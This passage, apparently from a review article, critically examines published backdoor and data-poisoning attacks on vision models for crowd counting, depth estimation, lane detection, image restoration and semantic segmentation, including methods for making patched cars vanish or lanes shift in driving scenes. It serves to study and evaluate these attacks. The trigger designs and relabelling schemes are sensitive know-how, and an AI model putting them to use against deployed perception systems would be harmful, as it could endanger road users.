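For the trigger, Sun and colleagues blended a picture of rain, snow or light into the whole image at 30 per cent strength. Rain and snow worked better than light, and larger triggers worked better than smaller ones. A 5×5-pixel patch left the predicted maps almost unchanged. The researchers conclude that crowd counting needs large, dense triggers, but a patch that small is a poor test of patches in general. Lan and colleagues' Hello Kitty trigger also failed at 25×25 pixels but succeeded at 55×55.

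The table gives the average ratio of predicted to true count on rainy images for five counting models, with a poisoning rate of 10 per cent. The dataset, ShanghaiTech B, has 716 street photographs with about 124 people each.

| Attacker's ratio | CSRNet | Bayesian | CAN | SFANet | KDMG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest model | 1.25 | 0.83 | 0.97 | 0.78 | 0.84 |
| 0.2 | 0.24 | 0.16 | 0.29 | 0.59 | 0.29 |
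| 0.5 | 0.47 | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.56 | 0.61 |
| 1.2 | 1.13 | 1.10 | 1.18 | 1.14 | 1.17 |
| 3 | 2.54 | 2.56 | 3.05 | 3.03 | 2.48 |

The printed formula for this measure also divides by $\rho$, so a perfect attack would score 1, but the tables only make sense without that division. On images without rain, the backdoored models' average counts were within 7 per cent of the truth, except for SFANet with a ratio of 3, which counted 23 per cent too many.

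As the first row shows, rain alone made the CSRNet without a backdoor overcount by a quarter. That is closer to the attacker's target ratio of 1.2 than the backdoored CSRNet came, so rain itself might explain the miscounts in the weaker attacks. It doesn't explain ratios of 0.2 or 3. When the researchers added rain to training images but kept the true labels, the ratio stayed near 1, so the false labels teach the model to miscount.

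Sun and colleagues find that lowering the count is generally easier than raising it, but this depends on how one measures the error. In absolute terms, CSRNet missed the target ratio of 0.2 by 0.04 and the target of 3 by 0.46. As a share of the target, those misses are 20 and 15 per cent, and by this measure all five models came closer to 3 than to 0.2. An average ratio also hides how much the images differ. A model that halves the count in half of the images and raises it by 50 per cent in the rest has a perfect clean score of 1.00.

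### Removing a car from a depth map

Monocular depth estimation predicts the distance to every visible surface from a single photograph. In *BadDepth*, Guo, Zhou and colleagues (2025) began by adapting the 2021 road-map attack directly, training a model to produce the same false depth map for every image with a white patch. The model learned to do this, but the researchers wanted to remove only the vehicle ahead, which carries the patch, and leave the rest of the scene in place.

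For each poisoned image, the attacker uses a segmentation model to find the car's outline, puts the patch on the car, and sets the depth inside the outline to zero. A depth-completion model then fills in the missing depths with estimates based on the surrounding ones.

A small example shows why the repair matters. Take a camera with a focal length $f$ of 720 pixels, mounted $h$ = 1.67 metres above a flat road. A road pixel $v$ rows below the horizon lies at a distance of

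$$Z = \frac{fh}{v} \approx \frac{1200}{v}$$

A car stands 20 metres ahead, and its rear covers the rows from 20 to 59. All depths below are in metres.

| Rows below horizon | True depth | Set to zero | Set to 80 | Completed with road |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20 (car) | 0 | 80 | 60 |
| 30 | 20 (car) | 0 | 80 | 40 |
| 40 | 20 (car) | 0 | 80 | 30 |
| 60 | 20 (road) | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 80 | 15 (road) | 15 | 15 | 15 |

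A depth of zero would put a surface against the lens, in a part of the image that should lie beyond road 20 metres away. A depth of 80 metres is also impossible, though it looks more reasonable. At row 40 the line of sight falls by 40/720 of a metre for every metre forward, so after 80 metres it is 4.4 metres below the camera, or 2.8 metres under the road. The map would show a car-shaped pit with a sheer edge where the tyres had been. In the last column the depth increases smoothly, as it would on an empty road.

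The paper describes this step inconsistently. In the overview, the car's depth is set to zero and the completion model then fills in the map, but in the equation the car stays at zero and only the area around it is completed. In KITTI, the driving dataset the experiments build on, a zero conventionally marks a pixel without a measurement, and training normally skips such pixels. If the equation is taken literally, a model trained on these maps might therefore learn nothing about the car.

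Guo and colleagues prepared the patch for outdoor use through five rounds of printing it, photographing it and using the photographed colour for the next print. They also varied the patch's angle, colour, size and position in the training images and added artificial fog, snow and frost. They pasted a car into each KITTI image, used patches of 40×40 pixels and poisoned 10 per cent of the data.

Their measure of success is $d_1$, normally a measure of accuracy. It is the share of pixels for which the predicted depth $d$ and the true depth $d^*$ differ by less than a factor of 1.25:

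$$\max\left(\frac{d}{d^*}, \frac{d^*}{d}\right) < 1.25$$

The table gives $d_1$, in per cent, inside the outline of the car, where a low value means a successful attack. The BadNets models were trained on the same false depth maps, but with a plain white patch and none of the added variation.

| | Unchanged, BadNets | Unchanged, BadDepth | Patch moved, BadNets | Patch moved, BadDepth | Snow, BadNets | Snow, BadDepth |
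|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BTS | 37.8 | 27.4 | 67.0 | 25.5 | 88.4 | 34.2 |
| DCDepth | 35.2 | 32.9 | 61.8 | 39.4 | 83.2 | 38.9 |
| IEBins | 20.8 | 19.9 | 68.4 | 26.6 | 74.5 | 30.1 |
| NeWCRFs | 16.9 | 16.7 | 57.6 | 18.1 | 73.4 | 19.8 |

A plain patch works nearly as well as BadDepth's on three of the four models until the patch moves or the weather changes. Guo and colleagues attribute BadDepth's lead to its varied training images. Their breakdown supports this for position, where adding all the variations lowered $d_1$ from 58.6 to 26.6 per cent, but less so for snow, where it fell only from 34.5 to 30.1. The breakdown's heading names BTS, but its last row matches the results for IEBins, on which BadNets scored 74.5 in snow. Most of the gap in snow must therefore have another cause, perhaps that pure white is hard to make out against snow.

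For a car at 20 metres, the measure counts any prediction between 16 and 25 metres as correct and any other as attacked, whether or not it matches the attacker's map. A prediction of 26 metres counts as much as one of 80, and so does one of 5, which would make the following car brake instead of crash. *Scratched Lenses, Shifted Depth*, a 2026 study of attacks that alter the camera instead of the model, handles this better. It separates attacks that make a vehicle appear closer from those that make it appear farther away, and subtracts the error that the model makes without the attack.

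The outdoor test has the same limitation. Guo and colleagues stuck the printed patch on the back of a real car and compared the predicted depth with and without it. The difference was between 10.2 and 13.9, presumably in metres, and between 6.6 and 12.6 with simulated weather. They do not give the car's distance. If it was 10 metres away, a difference of 10 could mean that the model placed it at 20 metres or at zero. If it was 50 metres away, a prediction of 60 would still have counted as correct under $d_1$. However, the example images show the car disappearing, while a BadNets patch had almost no effect.

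On clean images, the backdoored models' $d_1$ fell by at most one point, but their root-mean-square error, which gives large mistakes more weight, rose by 37 to 60 per cent. The researchers describe these models as very close to the models without a backdoor, which fits the change in $d_1$ but not the change in error. For NeWCRFs, the error rose from 2.1 to 3.4 metres while $d_1$ fell from 97.4 to 96.4 per cent. If that one per cent of pixels accounted for the whole increase, they would be wrong by about 27 metres each. One possible reason is that the model sometimes removes cars that carry no patch.

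Neither retraining on clean data for five rounds nor pruning (removing selected neurons) weakened the backdoor, but Guo and colleagues pruned only 10 per cent of the model. Sun and colleagues pruned up to 90 per cent of the neurons in selected layers of a crowd counter. This brought counts on rainy images back to 95 per cent of the true count but raised the average error on clean images from 92 to 416 people.

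### Consistency between views

BadDepth's completed maps are meant to look right, but Guo and colleagues did not test whether a model learns them more easily than crude ones. *GhostSplat* (Gao, Ding and colleagues, 2026) reports a related test on models that reconstruct a 3D scene from two photographs. These models represent the scene as many small coloured blobs, from which a program can render new views. The trigger is a faint wave pattern over the whole image rather than a patch.

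To insert a false object, the attacker picks a point in space and works out where it appears in each training view. The backdoored model then showed the object in all 11 new views the researchers rendered. When they trained with the object in only one of the target's two views, and changed nothing else, the success rate was about zero. Drawing the object at the same image position in every view also failed, because that position corresponds to a different point in space each time.

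The result probably does not carry over to single depth maps. A reconstruction model must fit all views with one set of blobs, so it has little room to show an object from only one direction. A depth model can output any map, and Guo and colleagues' first experiment showed that it can learn to output one unrelated to the image. For BadDepth, plausibility is more likely to help hide the poisoned data and the attack.

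A target can also be consistent across viewing angles but implausible. In another version, Gao and colleagues trained the model to replace part of the scene with an empty hole. The hole stayed in the right place from every angle, but the depth there rose by a median of 1,200 per cent, enough to make a surface 3 metres away appear 39 metres away.

### Moving lane markings

A lane detector returns each lane marking as a row of points. Some detectors find these points by classifying every pixel as lane or background, while others adjust a set of predefined lines. *Physical Backdoor Attacks to Lane Detection Systems in Autonomous Driving* (Han, Xu and colleagues, 2022) introduced an early backdoor for lane detectors. *Towards Stealthy and Effective Backdoor Attacks on Lane Detection* (Liao, Cao and colleagues, 2025) made the trigger look natural. Its method, DBALD, uses an image-generating model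 to add a patch of mud or a traffic cone to the road in the image, at the spot where small changes affect the detector's loss most.

The attacker can delete all lanes, rotate them by 9 degrees or shift them sideways by 60 pixels. For deletion, the success rate is the share of lanes that the model no longer detects. For rotation and shifting, it is the share of lane points that the model places within 20 pixels of the false lane. These are the results, in percentages, for the LaneATT detector on CULane, a set of city and motorway scenes, at a poisoning rate of 10 per cent.

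| Attack | Clean accuracy | Deleted | Rotated | Shifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0 | – | – | – |
| BadNets, white square in the corner | 72.8 | 49.3 | 43.4 | 47.4 |
| Han and colleagues | 72.5 | 71.2 | 56.2 | 63.7 |
| DBALD, mud | 74.2 | 81.7 | 73.5 | 74.2 |

Clean accuracy applies the same 20-pixel rule to the true lanes. DBALD's model therefore found the shifted lanes as reliably as the real ones, and most of its failures are probably points it would have missed anyway. Choosing the mud's position carefully helped less than it might appear from the table, since mud in random places still shifted 68.5 per cent of the points.

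The 20-pixel limit suits the shift. A model that ignores the trigger puts its points about 60 pixels from the false lane and scores close to zero. It suits the rotation less well, because a rotated lane starts at the same point as the true one and separates from it gradually. For a lane that runs straight up the image, the gap at a height of $L$ pixels above the pivot is

$$L \tan 9^\circ \approx 0.16\,L$$

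which stays below 20 pixels for the first 126 pixels. If the lane is 300 pixels tall, a perfect honest detector would score 42 per cent. Slanted lanes separate faster and would give a lower figure. Liao and colleagues do not report the honest model's score on any of the three attacks, so it is unclear how much of the 43.4 per cent for BadNets comes from a backdoor. Deletion has a similar problem, since honest detectors miss some lanes too.

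The attack needs few poisoned images. The supplement to *Towards Stealthy and Effective Backdoor Attacks on Lane Detection* reports that it still shifted 64.3 per cent of the lane points at a poisoning rate of 1 per cent. Trigger size had a larger effect than poisoning rate, and enlarging the mud patch from 10×10 to 40×40 pixels raised the success rate from 32.2 to 74.2 per cent. In tests on closed roads, the attack succeeded in 57 per cent of 100 photographs with real cones and 62 per cent of 50 photographs with real mud. Fine-tuning on clean images for 50 rounds lowered the digital attack's success rate only from 74.2 to 63.7 per cent.

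### Restored images

Image restoration removes noise from a photograph or increases its resolution, so the output is also an image. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *I2I Backdoor*, trained restoration networks to output one fixed picture of a bug whenever the trigger is present. They measured success by the similarity (SSIM) between the output and that picture, where 1 means identical, and set no cut-off. With a 16×16-pixel patch in the corner of a 128×128 image, a denoising network called DPIR scored 0.999, but its similarity to the correct result on clean images fell from 0.894 to 0.744. When the trigger was instead a faint pattern computed for the network, DPIR scored 0.994 and its results on clean images did not get worse.

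Anyone who looks through the training data would notice a bug in place of a street. *BadSR* (Guo, Wen and colleagues, 2025) instead changes each correct high-resolution image only slightly, so that a network's internal features for it resemble those of the attacker's picture. The backdoored model's output then contains only traces of that picture. Such an output would probably fail by Jiang and colleagues' measure, because the false label still resembles the original photograph.

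*BadSR* therefore uses a classifier trained to recognise the traces, and by this measure the attack succeeds on 81 to 90 per cent of images. The classifier is 92.4 per cent accurate, and its error rate is large compared with the difference between triggers. On one model, a BadNets patch scored 87.4 per cent and the paper's own trigger scored 87.8. The classifier did not flag any output from a model without a backdoor, so its errors more likely lower the success rates than raise them.

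*Detection Defenses* (2023) examines patch attacks on optical flow, the estimated motion of each pixel between two video frames. Its patches are adversarial examples, not backdoor triggers.

### Where the cut-off lies

| Study | Output counts as attacked if | Honest model on triggered images |
|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues, crowds | No cut-off; average ratio of counts | 0.77 to 1.25 |
| Guo and colleagues, depth | Depth is wrong by a factor of 1.25 or more | Not reported |
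| Liao and colleagues, lanes | Point is within 20 pixels of the false lane, or the lane is missing | Not reported |
| Jiang and colleagues, restoration | No cut-off; similarity to one picture | Not reported |
| Guo and colleagues, resolution | A classifier recognises the attacker's picture | 0% |
| Gao and colleagues, 3D scenes | Score for the false object exceeds 0.3 | 0% |

Only Gao and colleagues report what happens when the cut-off changes. Their score measures how strongly the false object's colour stands out in a small window around its intended position. They tested 200 scenes with the exact trigger and with its waves shifted by a quarter of a cycle.

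| Cut-off | Exact trigger | Shifted trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 99.0% | 31.5% |
| 0.3 | 96.5% | 19.0% |
| 0.4 | 95.5% | 8.0% |

With the exact trigger, the typical successful scene scored 0.93, so any reasonable cut-off gives nearly the same success rate. The shifted trigger often produces a faint object, and its success rate changes fourfold over the same range of cut-offs. Depth and lane attacks that work only partly, such as those in bad weather or with a small patch, are likely to be just as sensitive to their cut-offs of 1.25 for depth and 20 pixels for lanes.

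## 2025 and 2026: natural triggers, single objects and a wider set of attacks

Most attacks on semantic segmentation up to 2024 used an artificial pattern to make one class disappear into the background. *ConSeg* (2025) uses an ordinary object, such as a motorcycle, as the trigger. Another 2025 attack, on paired colour and thermal images, removes one car and leaves the others. BADSEG, which Zhang and colleagues published in March 2026, can also turn one kind of object into another or make a car appear on an empty road.

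### A motorcycle as the trigger

In 2021, Li and colleagues tried using walls and lawns already in the images as natural triggers. In *ConSeg*, the attacker instead cuts one object, such as a motorcycle, out of a training image along its outline in the label map and pastes it into other images that contain the victim class. The attacker keeps the pasted object's correct label but, as in earlier attacks, gives the victim's pixels the target label.

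In the last step, which is new, the attacker counts which classes most often occur in the same images as the target class and takes the top five. For each of these classes, the attacker relabels four random pixels on the victim object as that class. On Cityscapes, where the attack turns riders into road, the five classes are background, pavement, car, person and terrain. In the simplified example below, a rider (I) becomes road (R) with one stray label for pavement (P) and one for car (C).

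```
true map         rider to road    with stray labels
B B B B B B      B B B B B B      B B B B B B
B I I I B B      B R R R B B      B R P R B B
R I I I R R      R R R R R R      R R R C R R
P P P P P P      P P P P P P      P P P P P P
```

The researchers had noticed that a victim class is easier to relabel when the target class usually appears alongside it. Segmentation models learn from their training images which classes appear together, such as roads with pavements and cars. A rider relabelled as road does not fit these patterns because its surroundings do not look like those of a real road, so what the model learns from clean images makes the false label harder to learn. The stray labels inside the rider's outline are meant to imitate the surroundings of real road.

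This cannot be the whole explanation. The network's only input is the image, and the attacker adds no pavement or cars to it, so the stray labels give the network no new context. They only change the output that training rewards. Because the stray labels fall at random, the prediction with the lowest expected loss at each of a rider's pixels is 98 per cent road and 0.4 per cent for each of the other five classes. A model's prediction for real road probably looks similar, with most of the remaining probability on classes that often lie next to road. The false output may therefore be slightly easier for the network to produce, but the paper does not measure this.

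The table gives average success rates over six networks at a poisoning rate of 10 per cent, in per cent of victim pixels.

| | Cityscapes, rider to road | BDD100K, person to pavement | PASCAL VOC, person to cat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-grained attack of 2021 | 84.1 | 80.8 | 85.5 |
| Hello Kitty patch (IBA) | 98.5 | 87.7 | 96.0 |
| *ConSeg* | 98.1 | 97.6 | 97.7 |

*ConSeg* beat the 2021 attack in all 18 combinations of network and dataset. The average gain in the table is 14.3 points, slightly less than the 15.55 in the abstract. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the stray labels, because the two attacks also use different triggers. In a separate test that changed only the stray labels, they raised the success rate on every network.

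With labels from one to three extra classes, the success rate barely changed. A fourth class raised it by 5.1 points and a fifth by a further 8.8. These are large effects for eight more pixels, and the paper reports no repeated training runs, so some of the increase could be chance. The choice of classes also made less difference than we would expect from the context argument, since the success rate was above 96 per cent for every victim-target pair the researchers compared.

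The choice of motorcycle also made little difference. Other motorcycles, including some cut from BDD100K, gave success rates of 94.1 to 94.5 per cent on Cityscapes, compared with 94.5 per cent for the original. The rate was 89 per cent with the motorcycle on a road and 96 per cent with it on a building. This flexibility is convenient for an attacker, but it also means that real motorcycles probably activate the backdoor. The model would then erase riders from its predictions in ordinary traffic, much as the wall trigger of 2021 may have caused a model to label people indoors as palm trees.

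The paper doesn't report how often the backdoored models label riders as road when there is no trigger. The researchers shrank all images to 256 by 256 pixels, and the *ConSeg* models scored only 37 to 46 per cent mIoU on clean Cityscapes images, so they may have missed many riders anyway. The attack also worked with a trigger of 5×5 pixels, or 0.04 per cent of the image, while Lan and colleagues had almost no success with a patch that covered three times as large a share. Some of the reported success may therefore not depend on the trigger.

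Independent results on larger objects are more convincing. Brosch and Maag used *ConSeg* on Cityscapes to make models label cars as road, and it succeeded on 86 per cent of car pixels with DeepLabv3+ and 89 per cent with SegFormer.

The researchers also asked ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini whether training samples showed signs of a backdoor. The chatbots flagged 60 to 100 per cent of the Hello Kitty samples and none of the *ConSeg* samples. A rider labelled as road is still suspicious, even though a motorcycle in a street is not, and the paper recommends checking label maps against their images.

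### One car out of several

Attacks triggered by a Hello Kitty patch or a motorcycle are meant to make every car or rider in view disappear. Jiao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Object-Level Backdoor Attacks in RGB-T Semantic Segmentation with Cross-Modality Trigger Optimization*, instead wanted to remove only the object that carries the trigger. They present this as new, but OFBA, the checkerboard attack of 2023, already relabelled only the object under its patch. Their work adds a trigger for models that take two pictures of each scene, one from a colour camera and one from a thermal camera.

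For each poisoned pair of pictures, the attacker picks one car at random, skipping any that cover less than twice the trigger's area. The attacker puts the trigger at the car's centre and gives the whole car the target label. Any other cars in the image keep their correct label. The network therefore learns from images with several cars to tell patched cars from unpatched ones in the same scene.

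The researchers first tried Hello Kitty in colour and in grey, but a grey copy of a picture does not look like anything a thermal camera normally records. They therefore computed a matched pair of patterns $T$, starting from random noise. If $S$ is a model without a backdoor and $o \oplus T$ is a car with the patterns applied, they search for

$$\min_{T}\; \sum_{o} \mathcal{L}\big(S(o \oplus T),\, y_{\text{target}}\big)$$

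This is the usual way to make an adversarial patch. The colour pattern can be any texture, but the thermal one has to be a grid of 8×8 black and white squares so that someone could build it from simple heating or cooling materials. To preserve this grid, each search step computes one number per square and makes the square white or black depending on the number's sign.

On a model without a backdoor, the finished patch changed only 9 per cent of the car pixels to the target class. Poisoning raised this sharply (see the success rates below). FMB, a set of street scenes in difficult conditions such as fog and rain, has 1,220 training pairs, and MFNet has 784. The faint version appears at 10 per cent strength in the colour picture and 20 per cent in the thermal picture.

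| Trigger | FMB, 1% poisoned | FMB, 5% | FMB, 10% | MFNet, 1% | MFNet, 5% | MFNet, 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hello Kitty | 34.1 | 65.5 | 79.2 | 31.2 | 81.4 | 88.9 |
| Computed, full strength | 68.5 | 86.6 | 87.5 | 39.1 | 85.1 | 86.0 |
| Computed, faint | 24.7 | 85.1 | 87.6 | 23.4 | 81.0 | 85.8 |

At a poisoning rate of 1 per cent on FMB, the attacker alters only about 12 pairs, and the computed patch doubles the success rate. Its advantage shrinks as the poisoning rate rises, and on MFNet the Hello Kitty patch is ahead once the rate reaches 10 per cent. Given enough examples, a network can apparently learn any distinctive picture as a trigger. The faint version needs more examples but then does about as well as the opaque one.

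The success rate rose moderately with trigger size, from 78 per cent at 15×15 pixels to 88 per cent at 35×35. Attacks targeting the road (88 per cent) and person (87) classes succeeded somewhat more often than those targeting vegetation (81) and sky (80). In tests that varied the strengths of the two patterns, the colour texture contributed most of the effect. The thermal checkerboard was designed for physical use but was not built.

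Jiao and colleagues describe accuracy on clean images as stable, but on FMB it fell from 49.8 per cent mIoU to about 45. The drop was almost the same with 12 poisoned pairs as with 122, so much of it may come from differences between training runs.

They do not report how often an unpatched car beside a patched one gets the false label, which is the most direct test of an object-level attack, but their other figures allow a rough check. mIoU on triggered images, excluding the patched car, was 1.8 points below mIoU on clean images for the model without a backdoor, and 1.7 to 3.2 points below for the backdoored models. FMB has 15 classes, so mislabeling all the other cars could have lowered mIoU by up to 6.7 points. Most of those cars evidently kept their correct label, at least in images with more than one car.

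### The six attacks of BADSEG

An attacker might want to cause errors other than removing an object. Zhang and colleagues sort attacks by whether the victim and the target are objects or background, which gives four coarse types. Their examples are car to person (object to object), car to road (object to background), road to car (background to object) and pavement to road (background to background). They count poles, traffic lights and traffic signs as background. The maps below show the four false labels for one scene, with H for a person.

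```
true map    car to     car to    road to    pavement
            person     road      car        to road
B B B B     B B B B    B B B B   B B B B    B B B B
B C C B     B H H B    B R R B   B C C B    B C C B
R R R R     R R R R    R R R R   R C C R    R R R R
P P P P     P P P P    P P P P   P P P P    R R R R
```

A vehicle could hit a car that is labelled as road, brake suddenly when empty road is labelled as a car, or drive towards pedestrians when pavement is labelled as road. The 2021 attack matrix cannot represent the road-to-car attack, because the false car fills only a chosen part of the road.

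Two finer types of attack limit when the trigger works. An instance-level attack changes only the objects that carry the trigger, as in the colour-thermal attack. A conditional attack also requires the scene to have some property. In the experiments, the patched car had to be red. Zhang and colleagues combine both types with two label changes, car to person and car to road.

### Choosing the patch and the classes

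The attacker in BADSEG does not know which network the victim will train. The attacker therefore trains a substitute, called a surrogate model, on the available data and similar images from other sources, and uses it to choose the trigger and the classes.

For attacks on objects, the patch can be a circle, a square, a triangle or a Batman logo. It has six possible sizes, from a twelfth to half of the object's width, and three possible positions: the object's centre, a random point on the object or a random point outside it. The attacker can use one to five patches at seven levels of intensity, from faint to nearly opaque, which makes 2,520 combinations in total. Gradient methods, which improve a setting by small steps, can't move from a circle to a square, so Zhang and colleagues temporarily replace each choice with a weighted mixture of all its options.

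Suppose that the search currently gives option $i$ a probability $\xi_i$. Its weight in the mixture is

$$\eta_i = \frac{\exp\big((g_i + \ln \xi_i)/\tau\big)}{\sum_j \exp\big((g_j + \ln \xi_j)/\tau\big)}$$

where $g_i$ is random noise, which makes the search try different options, and $\tau$ is a temperature that falls as the search goes on. Take intensities of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6 with probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, and leave out the noise. At $\tau = 1$ the weights equal the probabilities, and the mixed intensity is 0.42. At $\tau = 0.1$ the middle option has more than 99 per cent of the weight, and the result is 0.401. The mixture changes smoothly with the probabilities, so the search can adjust them step by step to reduce the surrogate's loss on the false label maps. At the end, it keeps the most probable option for each setting.

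This search keeps the surrogate's parameters fixed, so it favours patches that already push an ordinary model towards the false map. A backdoor needs a patch that a model can easily learn, which may be a different one.

To choose the classes, the attacker averages the surrogate's internal features $F_p$ over all pixels $p$ of each class $k$, which gives a centre for the class, and measures the distance between centres:

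$$\mu_k = \frac{1}{n_k}\sum_{p:\,y_p = k} F_p \qquad\qquad d(i,j) = \lVert \mu_i - \mu_j \rVert_2$$

Here $n_k$ is the number of pixels of class $k$. A short distance means the network represents the two classes similarly, which should make one easier to relabel as the other. On BDD100K, the closest pair was building and vegetation, at a normalised distance of 0.067, followed by car and road at 0.074. Pavement and road ranked 17th, and person and car 18th. The researchers still chose pavement to road for their background attack.

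The choice of surrogate made little difference to the trigger settings. PSPNet and DeepLabv3 ranked the class pairs almost identically. ConvNeXt-T, a convolutional network that borrows design features from transformers, shared 13 of its 20 closest pairs with each of the other two.

### Which settings mattered

The main results on BDD100K, with a fifth of the training images poisoned, are below in per cent.

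| Attack | ConvNeXt-T | PSPNet | DeepLabv3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car to person | 93.5 | 90.9 | 93.7 |
| Car to road | 94.3 | 93.3 | 91.0 |
| Road to car | 98.4 | 97.8 | 95.9 |
| Pavement to road | 93.2 | 93.2 | 90.5 |

Success rates on ConvNeXt-T were still 88 to 93 per cent when the poisoning rate was lowered to 5 per cent. The easiest attack on every network was making it predict a car that was not there, probably in part because the model does not have to find the outline of a real object before changing its label. Brosch and Maag confirmed the high success rates on Cityscapes at a poisoning rate of 10 per cent, where the four attacks on DeepLabv3+ had success rates of 95 to 97 per cent.

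On clean images, ConvNeXt-T lost at most 0.6 points of mIoU, which supports Zhang and colleagues' conclusion that the attacks largely preserve accuracy. But PSPNet fell from 58.9 per cent to between 49 and 51 per cent in three of the four attacks, a loss that a user who knew the network's normal score would notice.

The shape of the patch made little difference. Success rates for the four shapes were within three points of each other in every attack, and the Batman logo had no consistent advantage over a plain circle. Size also made little difference within the tested range. At an intensity of 0.2, the success rate for attacks on cars was about 89 per cent, and from 0.4 upwards it was mostly 93 to 95 per cent.

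This makes the elaborate search look less important than the paper suggests. For the car-to-road attack, the search chose a circle one eighth of the car's width, which scored 94.3 per cent, but a patch one sixth of the width scored 95.2. The main results for two of the attacks match settings that the search did not choose. For the car-to-person attack, it chose a triangle at intensity 0.6, but the reported score is that of a circle at 0.4.

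Position was the exception, and its effect depended on the target class. These are the success rates on ConvNeXt-T, in per cent:

| Position of the patch | Car to person | Car to road |
|---|---|---|
| Centre of the car | 93.5 | 94.3 |
| Random point on the car | 92.8 | 88.9 |
| Random point outside the car | 90.2 | 70.1 |

The drop for the car-to-road attack is much larger than in the work of Lan and colleagues, whose Hello Kitty patch worked equally well on and off the cars. Part of the reason may be that BADSEG's patch is only an eighth as wide as the car. A distant car 80 pixels wide gets a 10-pixel patch, which may be too small to affect objects elsewhere in the image. But the car-to-person attack uses similar patches on the same cars and loses only three points. The paper doesn't explain this difference, and repeated training runs would show whether it is real.

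Pavement to road was the only attack that needed several patches. It succeeded on 49 per cent of pavement pixels with one patch, 93 per cent with five and 95 per cent with ten. For road to car, using five patches instead of one lowered the success rate from 98 to 96 per cent. Zhang and colleagues suggest that several patches cover a large background region better. However, the pavement patches were at most 2.5 per cent of the image's width, and Lan and colleagues had turned most pavement pixels into road with one Hello Kitty patch about twice as wide. A single larger patch might therefore replace the ten small ones.

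The instance-level attack made the model label a single patched car as road on 91 per cent of its pixels. This success rate counts only the patched car, but the model still seems to have labelled the other cars correctly, because the score on the remaining pixels was only 0.35 points below clean mIoU. On BDD100K, mislabelling all the other cars would lower mIoU by nearly five points, since Yu and colleagues measured an IoU of 90 per cent for cars and the mean covers 19 classes.

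The evidence for the conditional attack is weaker. The model labelled 90 to 92 per cent of the pixels on patched red cars as road when road was the target class, and 95 to 99 per cent as people when people were the target. But Zhang and colleagues report no success rate for patched cars of other colours, so the model may have learned to respond to the patch regardless of colour. An attacker can prevent this by adding correctly labelled images of patched cars in other colours to the training data, but they do not mention doing so. Such counterexamples made a large difference in the medical attack by Feng and colleagues.

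BADSEG's patches are harder to see than earlier ones. The altered images had a PSNR of 35 to 52 decibels, compared with 24.5 for Hello Kitty. PSNR compares only the images, though, and the label map of a car-to-person attack still contains people in the shape of cars. Zhang and colleagues suggest sticking a printed patch on the back of a parked car, but all their tests were digital.

### Similar classes or common classes

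With road as the target, the attack's success rate ranged from 94 per cent for cars to 1 per cent for trains. Zhang and colleagues attribute the failure on trains to their rarity in the data, but conclude that across all classes the attack works better when victim and target are similar. Rarity could explain the whole pattern just as well, since the network's features for a rare class are likely to be poor and therefore unlike those for road.

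The dataset paper by Yu and colleagues allows a rough test. The table lists BADSEG's success rates alongside the IoU of a segmentation model without a backdoor and the number of objects of each class in BDD100K's tracking videos, which indicates how common the class is.

| Victim class | Turned into road (%) | Objects in tracking videos | IoU without a backdoor (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 94.3 | 97,000 | 90.2 |
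| Bicycle | 79.7 | 1,800 | 49.9 |
| Bus | 78.5 | 1,500 | 68.3 |
| Person | 75.0 | 24,000 | 62.4 |
| Truck | 72.6 | 4,600 | 50.5 |
| Rider | 40.5 | 1,000 | 22.1 |
| Motorcycle | 40.5 | 685 | 35.5 |
| Train | 1.4 | 34 | 0 |

The three rarest classes have the three lowest success rates. Success correlates even more strongly with the IoU (0.95), although the IoU comes from a different network. This makes sense, because a model has to be able to find trains before it can learn to relabel them.

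Rarity also limits how many images the attacker can poison, because trains can be relabelled only in images that contain them. The segmentation data has only a few dozen trains, so at most a few dozen of its 7,000 training images could contain the false label. It has a few hundred riders but almost 60,000 cars. Even at a poisoning rate of 5 per cent, an attack on cars would have about 2,000 relabelled examples.

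Zhang and colleagues' experiments with different targets separate the two explanations better, because the victim is always a common class, cars. If similarity were decisive, cars should be much easier to turn into road than into a class the network represents very differently. But the attack succeeded on 94.3 per cent of car pixels whether the target was road or vegetation, although vegetation is not among the classes closest to cars. The rate was 92.5 per cent for sky and at least 90 per cent for all 18 target classes. It was 93 per cent even for trains, a rare class, because the attacker supplies the missing examples by relabelling cars.

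Frequency and ease of recognition therefore explain these results better than similarity does. Neither explains everything, since bicycles did slightly better than people, a far more common class. Similarity may play some part in such differences. To settle the question, someone would have to poison the same number of examples of each class and compare pairs of classes at different distances.

### Results on transformers

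Zhang and colleagues repeated all six attacks on three transformers, again on BDD100K. ViT-B and DeiT-S cut the image into fixed squares and let each square draw on every other one. Swin-T compares nearby squares within small windows and shifts the windows from layer to layer. The success rates, in per cent, were close to those on ConvNeXt-T:

| Attack | ViT-B | DeiT-S | Swin-T |
|---|---|---|---|
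| Car to person | 91.9 | 91.5 | 93.8 |
| Car to road | 92.5 | 90.4 | 94.9 |
| Road to car | 97.1 | 96.8 | 98.2 |
| Pavement to road | 91.9 | 90.2 | 93.3 |
| Single car to road | 89.3 | 88.7 | 91.0 |
| Red car to road | 90.7 | 90.1 | 92.2 |

Swin-T was the most vulnerable in every row. The researchers suggest that its windows preserve the signal of a small local patch, while in ViT-B and DeiT-S the patch competes with the whole scene for attention. But the differences are only one to five points. The paper also doesn't report clean accuracy for these transformers without a backdoor, so it is unknown how much the attack lowers accuracy on clean images.

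On Cityscapes, Brosch and Maag found that SegFormer had attack success rates of 86 to 95 per cent for the four coarse attacks and less than 30 per cent for the Hello Kitty attack. Transformers are no safer when the patch lies on the car. Zhang and colleagues did not move the patch off the car in their transformer tests, so it is unknown whether attention would prevent the drop from 94 to 70 per cent they saw on ConvNeXt-T.

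## 2025 and 2026: promptable segmentation models

The attacks on semantic segmentation described so far need a victim class and a target class, which promptable models do not have. The user marks something in the image with a point, box or mask, and the model returns the pixels that belong to it without naming it. Two research groups have planted backdoors in SAM2, a widely used promptable model. One found that plain BadNets poisoning almost never works on it, while the other reports success rates of about 91 per cent from poisoned data alone.

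### Masks without classes

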